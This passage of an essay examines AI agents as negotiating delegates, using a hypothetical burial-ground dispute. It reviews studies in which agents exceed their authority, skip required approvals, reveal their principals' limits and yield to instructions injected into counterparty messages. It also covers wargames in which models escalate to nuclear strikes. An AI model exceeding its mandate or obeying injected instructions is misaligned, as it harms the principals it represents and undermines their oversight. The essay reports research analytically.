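No mandate can settle every detail, so a negotiator needs some discretion. People have long disagreed about how much discretion political representatives should have. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that their member of Parliament owed them his judgement, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The opposite view is that representatives should follow voters' instructions. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argued that representatives need room to judge but should not often go against the wishes of the people they represent, and owe them good reasons when they do.

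Burke's argument has some force for a delegate, which hears the company's arguments while the community does not. But although voters can remove a member who judges badly, removing the delegate would not undo a trench it had agreed to. The community may also think that only its elders can decide what the dead are owed, in which case an outsider's good judgement is irrelevant.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, lets the principal decide how much discretion an agent has. Liu bases the duties in his benchmark on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law. Under the duty of obedience, an agent may take binding steps only within the authority it has been given, and must ask before going further. A community can therefore write a broad mandate if it wants its delegate to use its own judgment, as Burke thought representatives should, or a narrow one if it doesn't.

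Exceeding a mandate is different from moderating a demand. Suppose the mandate allows a tunnel in return for recognition, an apology and at least 40, although the community would have accepted 30 if it had negotiated in person.

| What the delegate accepts | Does the mandate allow it? | Would the community have accepted it in person? |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel for 42, with recognition and an apology | Yes | Yes |
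| The same, with a fence across the mourners' path | Yes, because it doesn't mention the path | No |
| Tunnel for 35, with recognition and an apology | No | Yes |
| Tunnel for 55, without them | No | No |

Taking 42 when the company might have paid 50 is ordinary discretion, even if it is poor bargaining. Agreeing to the fence moderates the community's demands without breaking the mandate. Accepting 35 is an unauthorised concession that the community would probably forgive. Only agreeing to the tunnel without an apology both breaks the mandate and concedes something the community would have refused to concede.

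### How often agents exceed their authority

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, tests 252 situations, such as a refund claim or the sale of a bicycle, against seven tactics each, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The other side is a fixed program that concedes a set fraction of the remaining gap each time the agent rejects an offer, and accepts anything within its cap. If the agent reveals the principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and moves no further.

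The principal is also a program, and consulting it uses one of the agent's turns. It approves any offer that meets its current limit. In 30% of the scenarios, it tightens that limit at the third turn. In 10%, no deal satisfies the final mandate, so the agent should walk away.

Liu ran 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios. Depending on the model, they negotiated faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases. A simple rule-based agent did so in 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the benchmark generates its scenarios. Of the models' 13,755 agreements, 48% breached at least one duty.

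That last figure includes leaks of private information, so the separate rates are more useful for measuring concessions.

| Breach | Share of negotiations, from the best model to the worst | Equivalent at the burial ground |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms worse than the principal's limit | 1% to 26% | Leasing the pasture for less than the minimum |
| Accepting an offer or sharing a document without the required approval | 2% to 23% | Signing for a tunnel before the elders have read the apology |
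| Telling the other side the principal's limit | 2% to 80% | Letting the company know that the community would take 30 |

All but the two smallest of the 17 models, both Qwen models, accepted terms below the limit in at most 6% of negotiations. But 15 of the 17 failed to get a required approval more often than they broke the limit. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most faithful model, broke the limit in 1% of negotiations and skipped an approval in 10%. A delegate that skips approvals could agree to an apology whose wording the community has not approved.

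Agents also missed changes to their principal's limits. After the principal had tightened its limit, 13% of the agreements met only the old one. If a community allowed a tunnel and then withdrew permission, perhaps after a survey found graves deeper than expected, its delegate could still sign on the earlier terms.

Many failures were missed deals rather than unauthorised concessions. About 90% of the scenarios allowed a faithful deal, but the median model reached a deal, faithful or not, in only 55% of all scenarios. For a principal who would have made the missed deals in person, the model was in effect a harder negotiator. A rule-based agent that never conceded was no more faithful. The other side walked out on it in 97% of the scenarios, and it succeeded in 13%, mostly where walking away was correct.

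An instruction hidden in the other side's message, such as an order to accept the offer, raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points. When the other side used false deadlines or invented company policies, the rate did not detectably change. In *Loyal Agents*, by contrast, false urgency changed GPT-5.5's financial advice, so resistance to pressure seems to depend on the task or the model.

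Some of this is fairly easy to prevent. Liu added code that checked each binding step by the model Qwen3.5-9B, and the code stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. The share of faithful negotiations didn't rise significantly, partly because the code did not inspect messages for leaks. A set of prompts from another benchmark also reduced breaches, but the model then closed deals in 26% of the scenarios instead of 59%, and it negotiated faithfully less often. The community would probably want the code, because it could block any signature until the elders had approved the route and the apology. It would not protect the mourners' path if nobody had listed it.

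The rates may overstate the problem for the best current agents. Liu switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that a model can write before it answers, in the models that allowed this, and set it to low in the others. He tested no closed models and none larger than 120 billion parameters. But he found no significant improvement with size, so the results don't show that a larger model would be safe. The principals in the benchmark also had only price limits, private facts and documents that needed their consent, and none of them held anything sacred.

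### Sacred and mundane issues in the same talks

Chen's (2025) MIT thesis, *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, comes closest to a direct test. Chen asked whether generative AI can respect people's values and beliefs while leaving the decisions to them, using language-model prompts from simulated negotiations that combined "sacred" values with "mundane" interests that people can trade. Chen counted the outcomes of two-party negotiations and also assessed qualities such as transparency and consent.

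The bots traded mundane interests very well. They struggled with beliefs and values, oversimplifying the moral reasoning or obscuring cultural considerations. Chen recommends that people check the results and that developers add technical safeguards for important values.

This supports the suspicion that skill at bargaining over money doesn't carry over to sacred issues. It doesn't settle whether a delegate would harden or moderate a demand, because oversimplification could lead the delegate either to reject the tunnel or to sell the surface route. The negotiations were also simulated, so no community had to live with the result. Later studies of AI negotiators have mostly dealt with prices and points, but they add evidence about why an agent might concede.

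### What a score leaves out

An agent may concede something its principal holds sacred because whatever guides its choices gives that thing no weight, as some of the mandates considered earlier did with the apology. It may also do so because the weight is finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

Nothing in the mathematics of bargaining requires a finite weight. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language agents in realistic negotiations, represents each party's preferences by a function

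*u*<sub>*i*</sub>: Ω → ℝ ∪ {−∞}

Here Ω is the set of possible outcomes, and the function gives party *i*'s value for each. The value is a real number, or minus infinity for an outcome the party will never accept. The community could assign minus infinity to the surface route and to any tunnel without an apology, and real numbers to everything else. An agent that only had to compare definite offers would then behave as the community wants.

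Someone has to describe the possible outcomes, Ω, before an agent can value them. If Ω distinguishes routes and payments but not apologies, a tunnel with an apology and a tunnel without one are the same outcome and must have the same value. An agent can't apply "never" to a difference that its list of issues omits, even if it understands the word perfectly.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that agents that can only optimise individual preferences will often fail to cooperate, and suggests that language-model agents could instead make commitments based on values. Values give an agent more to reason with than preferences do, because they include norms for situations nobody has foreseen. For example, the value "We don't disturb the dead, and we deal with people who make amends" might lead a delegate to protect the path and ask for an apology, although the value mentions neither. The proposal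 is untested, and the paper lists an obvious weakness as an open question: how to stop agents from falsely claiming principled commitments.

When nobody sets a price, models don't reliably undervalue their users' interests. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much compensation a model required before accepting an inconvenience, such as a longer route, on a user's behalf. The models sometimes gave up the user's comfort for a small sum and sometimes refused money that came with no inconvenience. Accepting a longer route is a much smaller concession than giving up a grave, but the result counts against the idea that a model left to itself will concede everything, since its guesses may just be erratic.

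### Agreeable offers

Developers train chat models to be helpful and pleasant, which may make them poor at holding out. The clearest signs come from a three-player chip game much like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play it and then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI agents. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. A player might offer two green chips for three blue ones, and either of the other players could accept.

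In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest possible joint gain and groups of people 59%. People mostly proposed swapping roughly equal numbers of chips and usually stood to gain from the trade. The AI agents often offered more chips than they requested, up to five for one, and more often proposed trades that would lose them money. The other AI agents usually accepted. Agents that had committed their chips early then lacked them for better trades later.

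Qian and colleagues call this a concessionary posture and say its causes remain unclear. They suggest that training on cooperative conversations rewards models for avoiding friction, that the models become passive because they get no feedback on outcomes during the game, and that they have learned to avoid lopsided results. Any of these could lead a delegate to soften a refusal.

The experiment can't show that a delegate would make concessions its principal had not authorised. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two models in the main comparison, date from 2024. Each played only against copies of itself, so whatever one agent gave away went to another agent of the same kind. The players also had no limits or prohibitions to break, so an agent that handed over five chips for one was willing to lose value but wasn't disobeying anyone.

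In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted in negotiations over several issues. The agents understood it and used it in their offers, but they did not consistently ask for something they valued highly in return. The final agreements depended more on the opening offers than on what either side cared about. When the agents had to state what they wanted for each concession, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

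A delegate with this habit might work out that the company badly wants to avoid the detour and agree to a tunnel as a gesture of goodwill, leaving the apology for later. The community would then have given up its main leverage before getting what it most wanted. Whether this breaks the mandate depends on whether the tunnel agreement is binding before the apology is made.

Developers may also train for agreement deliberately. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models on 25 pairs of characters with opposed values, such as one who respects tradition and avoids risky new ideas. Another model judges whether the two have explicitly accepted the same plan. It is instructed to say yes once they have settled the core of a solution, even if they are still discussing minor implementation details. A yes doesn't show whether the agreement betrays one side's values. In a dispute over a burial ground,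 the judge might treat both the depth of the tunnel and the wording of the apology as minor details.

### Choosing agents that close deals

People choosing among agents may favour those that concede, even if developers don't train them to. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes an MIT competition that shows how this could happen. The 278 participants wrote prompts for agents, which then bargained in 180,098 negotiations over things such as a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and force).

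Warm agents earned more than cold ones across all negotiations because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points than cold agents in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents showed the opposite pattern. The participants chose their own prompts, so warmth may have gone together with other good instructions. Still, the transcripts show a plausible mechanism, since warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, both of which were associated with reaching deals.

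Suppose an agent that holds firm closes 60% of its negotiations and earns 12 per deal, while a warm agent closes 90% and earns 9. Their averages per negotiation are 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so anyone comparing averages will choose the warm agent. If some of its additional deals include things the principals would have refused to sell, the average still counts those deals as successes. The principals may not correct this error, since the employees in Anthropic's experiment did not notice when a weaker model got them worse terms.

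A warm agent can thank the company, ask what it needs and still refuse the surface route. Its questions might even uncover the apology that makes the tunnel possible. The danger to a sacred demand comes instead from a performance record that counts every impasse as a failure.

Liu's results complicate this argument because the models that closed more deals were usually more faithful too. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between closing rate and faithfulness was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But most of Liu's scenarios allowed a faithful deal, so being faithful usually included reaching one. A rule-based agent that took the first offer closed every deal but broke the principal's limit in 99% of scenarios. If acceptable deals were rare, as they may be when the demand is sacred, the closing rate would be a much worse guide to faithfulness.

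In the supply-chain study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer had private information about demand. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none.

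So the strongest models could almost always reach agreement without accepting a loss, helped by prompts that contained the formulas for profit. A delegate can check a contract against a formula, but the community has no formula for whether an apology is good enough. The result suggests that better models will make fewer unauthorised concessions on price, but it doesn't show whether they will also make fewer on the graves.

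The study also found that instructions can change an agent's default style of bargaining. A firm can tell its agent to act as if delay costs it little, whatever delay really costs. Among the factors the experiment varied, these stated levels of patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the sides divided the gains. The developer also mattered. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. A community leasing out land is in the seller's position, so the same mandate could produce a softer or firmer delegate depending on which developer's model the community uses.

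### How models weigh lives and duties

When the mandate doesn't cover an issue, a delegate may fall back on judgements it acquired in training about what matters. If those judgements treated sacred things as tradable, delegates would tend to moderate their principals' demands, whereas they would tend to harden them if the models were more rigid than people. Researchers have found signs of both.

The best-known evidence of trading comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025). As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe the method, the researchers had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes *x* and *y* have averages *μ*<sub>*x*</sub> and *μ*<sub>*y*</sub> and variances *σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² and *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>², then

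P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The averages that best fit the choices also give exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. They found that the values became more coherent in larger models and survived changes in wording and language.

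This method, like Cavatorta and colleagues' ranking of peace deals, gives even a refusal a finite weight, so it can make language models look indifferent to one of the strongest taboos. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the procedure, counts any answer that doesn't choose an option as half a vote for each. If a model refused to choose between two groups of people in 80 of 100 trials and split the others 12 to 8, the record would show 52 votes to 48, and a strong objection to the question would look like near-indifference between the groups.

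The same paper finds that the fitted values are orderly in at least one respect, since saving more people of a given religion or country almost always ranked above saving fewer. But it also reports a gap between these values and the models' behaviour. Trade-offs inferred from forced choices may therefore be a poor guide to what a delegate would concede.

The rates at which models trade one outcome for another also change with the task. Trhlik and colleagues embedded similar choices in tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. In a related test on rankings of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so more capable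 models may not be more consistent.

A shift of that size could reverse a decision about the burial ground. An agent that values the graves at 40 and the pasture at 30 will accept the surface route for anything above 70. If a change of context multiplied the value of the graves by 2.47, the agent would want more than 128.8, but the company can pay at most 100. The same model could therefore moderate the demand in one conversation and protect it in another. None of the tasks was a negotiation, though, so the size of the shift in a negotiation is unknown.

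Other studies find models refusing trade-offs that people accept. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how models and 150 people chose which patient should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, people often weighed a patient's serious crimes against factors such as dependent children, while the models often did not. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models are also more prone than people to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than comparable harm caused by doing nothing.

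Both tendencies would push a delegate towards hardening its principal's demands. A delegate with a strong omission bias might reject the tunnel because agreeing to it would be a harmful act, and then regard a court-imposed trench as somebody else's doing.

Language models can judge moral dilemmas differently after discussing them with copies of themselves. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas to judge alone and in discussions between two or three copies of the same model. The discussions lasted six rounds, and the copies were told to work towards a shared judgement. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several others, the odds of a higher approval rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about less direct harm, such as flipping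 a switch.

Human groups shift in a similar direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The groups of models instead became either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between people. Greater impartiality is a fault in a delegate. The burial-ground community hired its delegate to care about these graves in particular, and a delegate that began to weigh them impartially against cheaper water for thousands of households might well concede the surface route. The copies in the experiment had no principals and were told to agree, so they resembled a committee more than two opposing negotiators.

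Arguments from an opponent can have a similar effect. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that models that changed their verdict often adopted values that only their opponent had raised. This convergence in values was associated with consensus. A company's delegate that kept talking about the pipeline's public benefit could therefore change what the community's delegate treats as important, without offering more money or lying.

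Models may not even have a consistent ranking of moral values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues that researchers should test for one before they ask whether a model's values match people's. Its test covers seven moral principles and checks for transitivity, meaning that a model that rates A worse than B and B worse than C also rates A worse than C. Suppose a delegate rates disturbing the dead as worse than breaking a promise to the elders, breaking the promise as worse than denying poor families a payment, and denying the payment as worse than disturbing the dead. If the draft agreement protects the graves and keeps the promise but pays the families nothing, the company can offer to pay them in exchange for a trench through the graves, and the delegate will consider that an improvement.

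## Language models in simulated crises between states

Simulated crises between states suggest that an AI delegate might concede too little, whereas the burial-ground community has reason to fear one that concedes too much. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and none ever chose an option that gave ground. A delegate that behaved this way would harden almost any demand. But these models had no principal, and the rules gave them little reason to concede.

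### Earlier crisis games

Researchers have found that language models tend to escalate in wargames. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put off-the-shelf models in charge of invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases the games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Other researchers have had models replay the two world wars or play the board game Diplomacy, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

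Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. In describing the result, Jensen and colleagues say that the models' responses can be more aggressive than the experts' and change with the scenario, while Payne calls the models significantly more aggressive. Both studies mainly concern how far models escalate, not whether they will yield.

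### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

Payne simulated crises between two fictional states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

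On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from symbolic gestures of restraint to unconditional surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions, and the other 21 applied diplomatic, economic, military or nuclear pressure. The program gave each action a score, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

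The program also kept a balance of territory, which represented overall strategic advantage. The side whose action had the higher score gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two scores. A side won outright if it led by 5, and otherwise the side ahead at the time limit won. A game could also end if one side surrendered or if both launched all-out nuclear war at once. Actions at the nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action it had replaced.

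No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but they did so by switching to a weaker form of pressure. Threats seldom made the other side back off. The rival chose a milder action on the next turn after only 27% of 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

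In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. That count includes two options higher on the escalation ladder that only threaten a strike, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 to that level.

### Deadlines and reasons

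In the nine games with no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four that it played against other models. In the 12 games with a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, it won six of its eight and reached the level of a nuclear strike in every one. Claude won six out of six games without a deadline and two out of six with one.

One of the deadline games was a contest for mineral deposits, in which whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

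A deadline often makes bargainers more flexible, because they lose the deal if they run out of time. In this game there was no deal to lose, and whoever was behind at the deadline lost, so the trailing side had a strong incentive to take a large risk on the last turn.

Time pressure may not be the only cause of the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two. The prompts make this problem worse. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read about the nuclear taboo and then that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

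The models mostly cited reputation as their reason for refusing to yield. Claude, playing against a copy of itself, wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

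But the models had read much the same thing in their instructions. In all three scenarios without a deadline, the prompt included a warning to at least one leader that backing down or appearing weak would encourage challengers or drive away allies. Later in the same game against its copy, Claude quoted a line from its briefing, that the opportunity might not come again, and called it an instruction to press its advantage. The written reasons therefore can't show that the models bring a fear of conceding to every negotiation, since the models may only have been taking their briefings seriously.

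### Whether this counts as hardening

Payne's models played the leaders themselves, so they had no mandate to interpret and nobody to consult. The game can't measure hardening directly because there was no principal to compare them with. At most, it suggests that a model that fully takes on its principal's role won't soften the position on its own. Payne doesn't expect models to hold that role in real life. He told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use such systems to advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

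Casting a model as an adviser doesn't necessarily make it more restrained. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the prompt, the leadership expected the adviser to win. In one version, the state was going to win without a launch, but GPT-5.2 still recommended one in all 30 of its English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The mildest option was to pass, so this experiment didn't test concessions either.

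The scoring in Payne's game is a more serious problem for the inference. In simplified form, if one side's action scores *a* and its rival's scores *b*, the side gains

*k*(*a* − *b*)

in territory, where *k* is a positive constant. Proposing a ceasefire scores −15 and returning to pre-crisis positions scores 0. Whatever the rival does, the ceasefire proposal therefore costs 15*k* more territory. It might spare a few troops, since losses depend on how intense the fighting is, but the two sides could not sign an agreement that left both better off.

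If the same rule applied in the valley, the company would gain a strip of land whenever the community spoke more softly than the company did, and no sensible negotiator for the community would offer a tunnel. Real disputes usually have a bargaining range, but the game had none, so its result is weak evidence about whether models would refuse a deal that benefits both sides.

Still, the scoring doesn't explain everything. Making a symbolic gesture of restraint scored −5, only slightly less than returning to pre-crisis positions, on a ladder where neighbouring nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart. GPT-5.2 gave up far more by holding back in the games without deadlines, yet it never made the gesture. The models didn't see the scores, so they couldn't know how little it would lower their score. Even so, they were reluctant to choose anything described as a concession, even GPT-5.2, which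 was willing to lose territory to avoid a nuclear war.

A return to pre-crisis positions can be a concession even if the list of options does not label it as one. An army that withdraws after advancing 30 kilometres, for example, has given up territory. The finding that models never chose the eight options labelled as concessions therefore does not quite show that they never yielded anything.

No people played the game, so it can't show that models are less willing to concede than humans. People given the same rules and warnings about weakness might never have chosen a concession either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) includes a human comparison. It gave six models the same reading and choices as groups of students who had played through geopolitical crises, including one over Greenland.

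The game also provides little evidence about sacred values. Its disputes concerned minerals, alliances, military positions and the survival of a regime. Some of the eight concessions had a symbolic side, such as a withdrawal "with acknowledgment", but none was an apology or a recognition of the other side's claim. A model that refuses to withdraw its troops 50 kilometres might still acknowledge that a burial ground belongs to the people whose ancestors are buried there.

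Finally, the sample is small. Across the 21 games, models played a side 42 times. If a model had a 7% chance of conceding something each time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no concessions at all. The paper is a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, it reports eight comeback victories in one place and 12 in another. The absence of concessions is a simple count, though, and others can check it because Payne has published the code and the results.

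### Games with different rules

The closest thing to a replication gave a different result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players could write their own moves instead of picking from a list, and at first they also set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. When the researchers then gave that side an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

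League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come more from the goals of a game than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differs from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, so they can't say which difference explains the calmer results. Within their own game, however, the new objective seems to have been the main change before the nuclear strikes.

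That matters for delegates because a mandate is an explicit objective. "Keep the burial ground on our terms" is closer to the instruction that preceded the strikes than to the open-ended brief. A community that wants its delegate to look for a way out may have to say so in the mandate.

Models also escalate less when answering single questions than when playing long games. Jensen and colleagues put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, varying the country in charge and some of the wording. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58%.

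These rates are for single answers, whereas Payne's 95% is for whole games with about 31 choices each. If each choice by either player independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include it (1 − 0.981<sup>31</sup>). Game length therefore explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

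### Talks over territory

Simulations in which models could trade territory, recognition or access to holy places would be much more relevant to sacred values, but few exist. The closest is *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), which simulated the dispute over Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. The United States acquired the island peacefully in 1.9% of the valid games, and only three of the eight models ever produced this outcome.

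Models sometimes let territory change hands, but the low rate at which they do so isn't evidence that they harden their principals' demands, because the real parties might also have refused. In 1946, Denmark turned down a secret American offer of $100 million in gold for Greenland.

DeepSeek V3.2, the most prominent of the three models, reached the few agreements in a five-round sequence conducted entirely through Denmark. But since 2009 the law has left the decision on independence to the people of Greenland, so a settlement between Washington and Copenhagen could give away something that belonged to them, much as a regional government might sign away the burial ground without asking the community.

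The prompt's wording had a large effect in these games. All eight models became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt emphasized international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell almost to its earlier level. This preprint shares some of Payne's limitations, since it has no human players in the same games and its actors are states rather than delegates.

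AI has also helped people on opposite sides of a real conflict agree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models helped more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements between April and July 2024. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the statements, which included demands to world leaders. However, the participants had already chosen to work for peace. They also made every decision themselves, so the AI made no concessions on anyone's behalf.

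### Firm in crises, yielding in markets

In commercial experiments, agents have accepted trades that lost them money, and some have gone below their principals' limits. In Payne's nuclear crisis game, the models never made even a token concession. The comparison is inexact because the commercial experiments used different models and the crisis game offered no deals to accept. Even so, predicting how a delegate will treat something non-negotiable, such as a burial ground, requires knowing whether it will behave like those commercial agents or like the models in Payne's game.

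Payoffs are the simplest explanation. In a market, conceding usually brings a deal of some value, whereas in the crisis game it only lost territory. League and Dawson's experience fits this explanation, because their players found peaceful ways out until one side had to win. Touchent's results fit it partly. Launching guaranteed victory in every version of that game, and five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, but the Claude models often held back, so payoffs don't determine what every model does.

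The role a prompt assigns to a model may matter too. A shopping agent is prompted to act as somebody's assistant, while Payne prompted the models to act as presidents and premiers with reputations to defend. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. The models evidently adjust their advice to the state they are advising. They may be serving that state faithfully or caricaturing what such a state wants.

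Another explanation is that models learned about crises from texts in which states rarely yield. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a war or living with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their resolve in public, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Writing about shopping and customer service presumably contains far more compromise.

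Touchent offers some support for this view, because changing the language changed the decision while the payoffs and the role stayed the same. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched an unnecessary strike in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences that the prompt had left out. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings in the training data may be responsible, although he couldn't inspect that data.

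A mediator might also have made a difference. In Payne's game, a leader had to make any gesture alone, without knowing whether the rival would respond. A mediator could have proposed that both sides make one together. There is little evidence on this. The players in League and Dawson's first two games avoided war, apparently without a mediator, so models don't always need one. *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as mediators between other models playing the parties to a conflict, could be adapted to test whether a mediator helps.

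Each explanation predicts that a different change to the crisis game would produce concessions, and each has a different implication for the community's mandate.

| Explanation | Change that should produce concessions | Implication for the burial ground |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Let both sides sign a settlement worth more to them than fighting on | The delegate will yield on whatever its instructions don't reward it for keeping |
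| Role | Keep the rules but make the model a leader's assistant | A delegate that speaks as a tribal elder will be firmer than one that speaks as an agent |
| Training text | Keep the rules but describe the contest as a commercial one | Calling the talks a land conflict will make the delegate firmer than calling them a lease |
| No mediator | Add a neutral party that can propose simultaneous gestures | The delegate may hold back an offer until someone else proposes the exchange |

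Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, the instruction to resolve the dispute on one side's terms changed the goal, but it may also have made the game read more like the strategic texts that Panda and Reddie describe. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single version of one model, varying only the goals and whether the players choose from a list, which would help separate the effect of payoffs from the model's own tendencies. To measure hardening, the experiment would also need a principal for each side and a settlement that both principals would accept in person.

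## Whether an AI delegate can make a symbolic concession

Two delegates could follow their mandates perfectly and still miss a settlement that both principals would have reached in person, if that settlement depended on an apology. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Some disputes over sacred values become easier to settle when one side makes a symbolic concession.
2. Such a concession works because someone with the standing to make it gives up something of their own.
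3. An AI delegate has no such standing and loses nothing by conceding.
4. Delegation removes the meetings at which the principals would have made the concession themselves.

If all four are true, delegation can leave these disputes harder to settle even when the delegates are perfectly faithful.

In the burial ground case, the community's delegate refuses any tunnel without recognition and an apology, just as the community would. The water company's delegate has authority only over money, so it raises its offer after each refusal, up to 55, and the talks fail. Neither delegate has hardened its principal's position, because neither has turned down a deal that its principal would have accepted. But neither proposed the deal that would have worked. The company's chair might have apologised on the spot if she had walked among the graves with the elders.

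The evidence that symbolic concessions help comes mainly from the 2007 survey experiments, in which such concessions made absolutists less hostile to hypothetical peace deals. The premises about standing, cost and meetings are more doubtful.

### Sad and angry opponents

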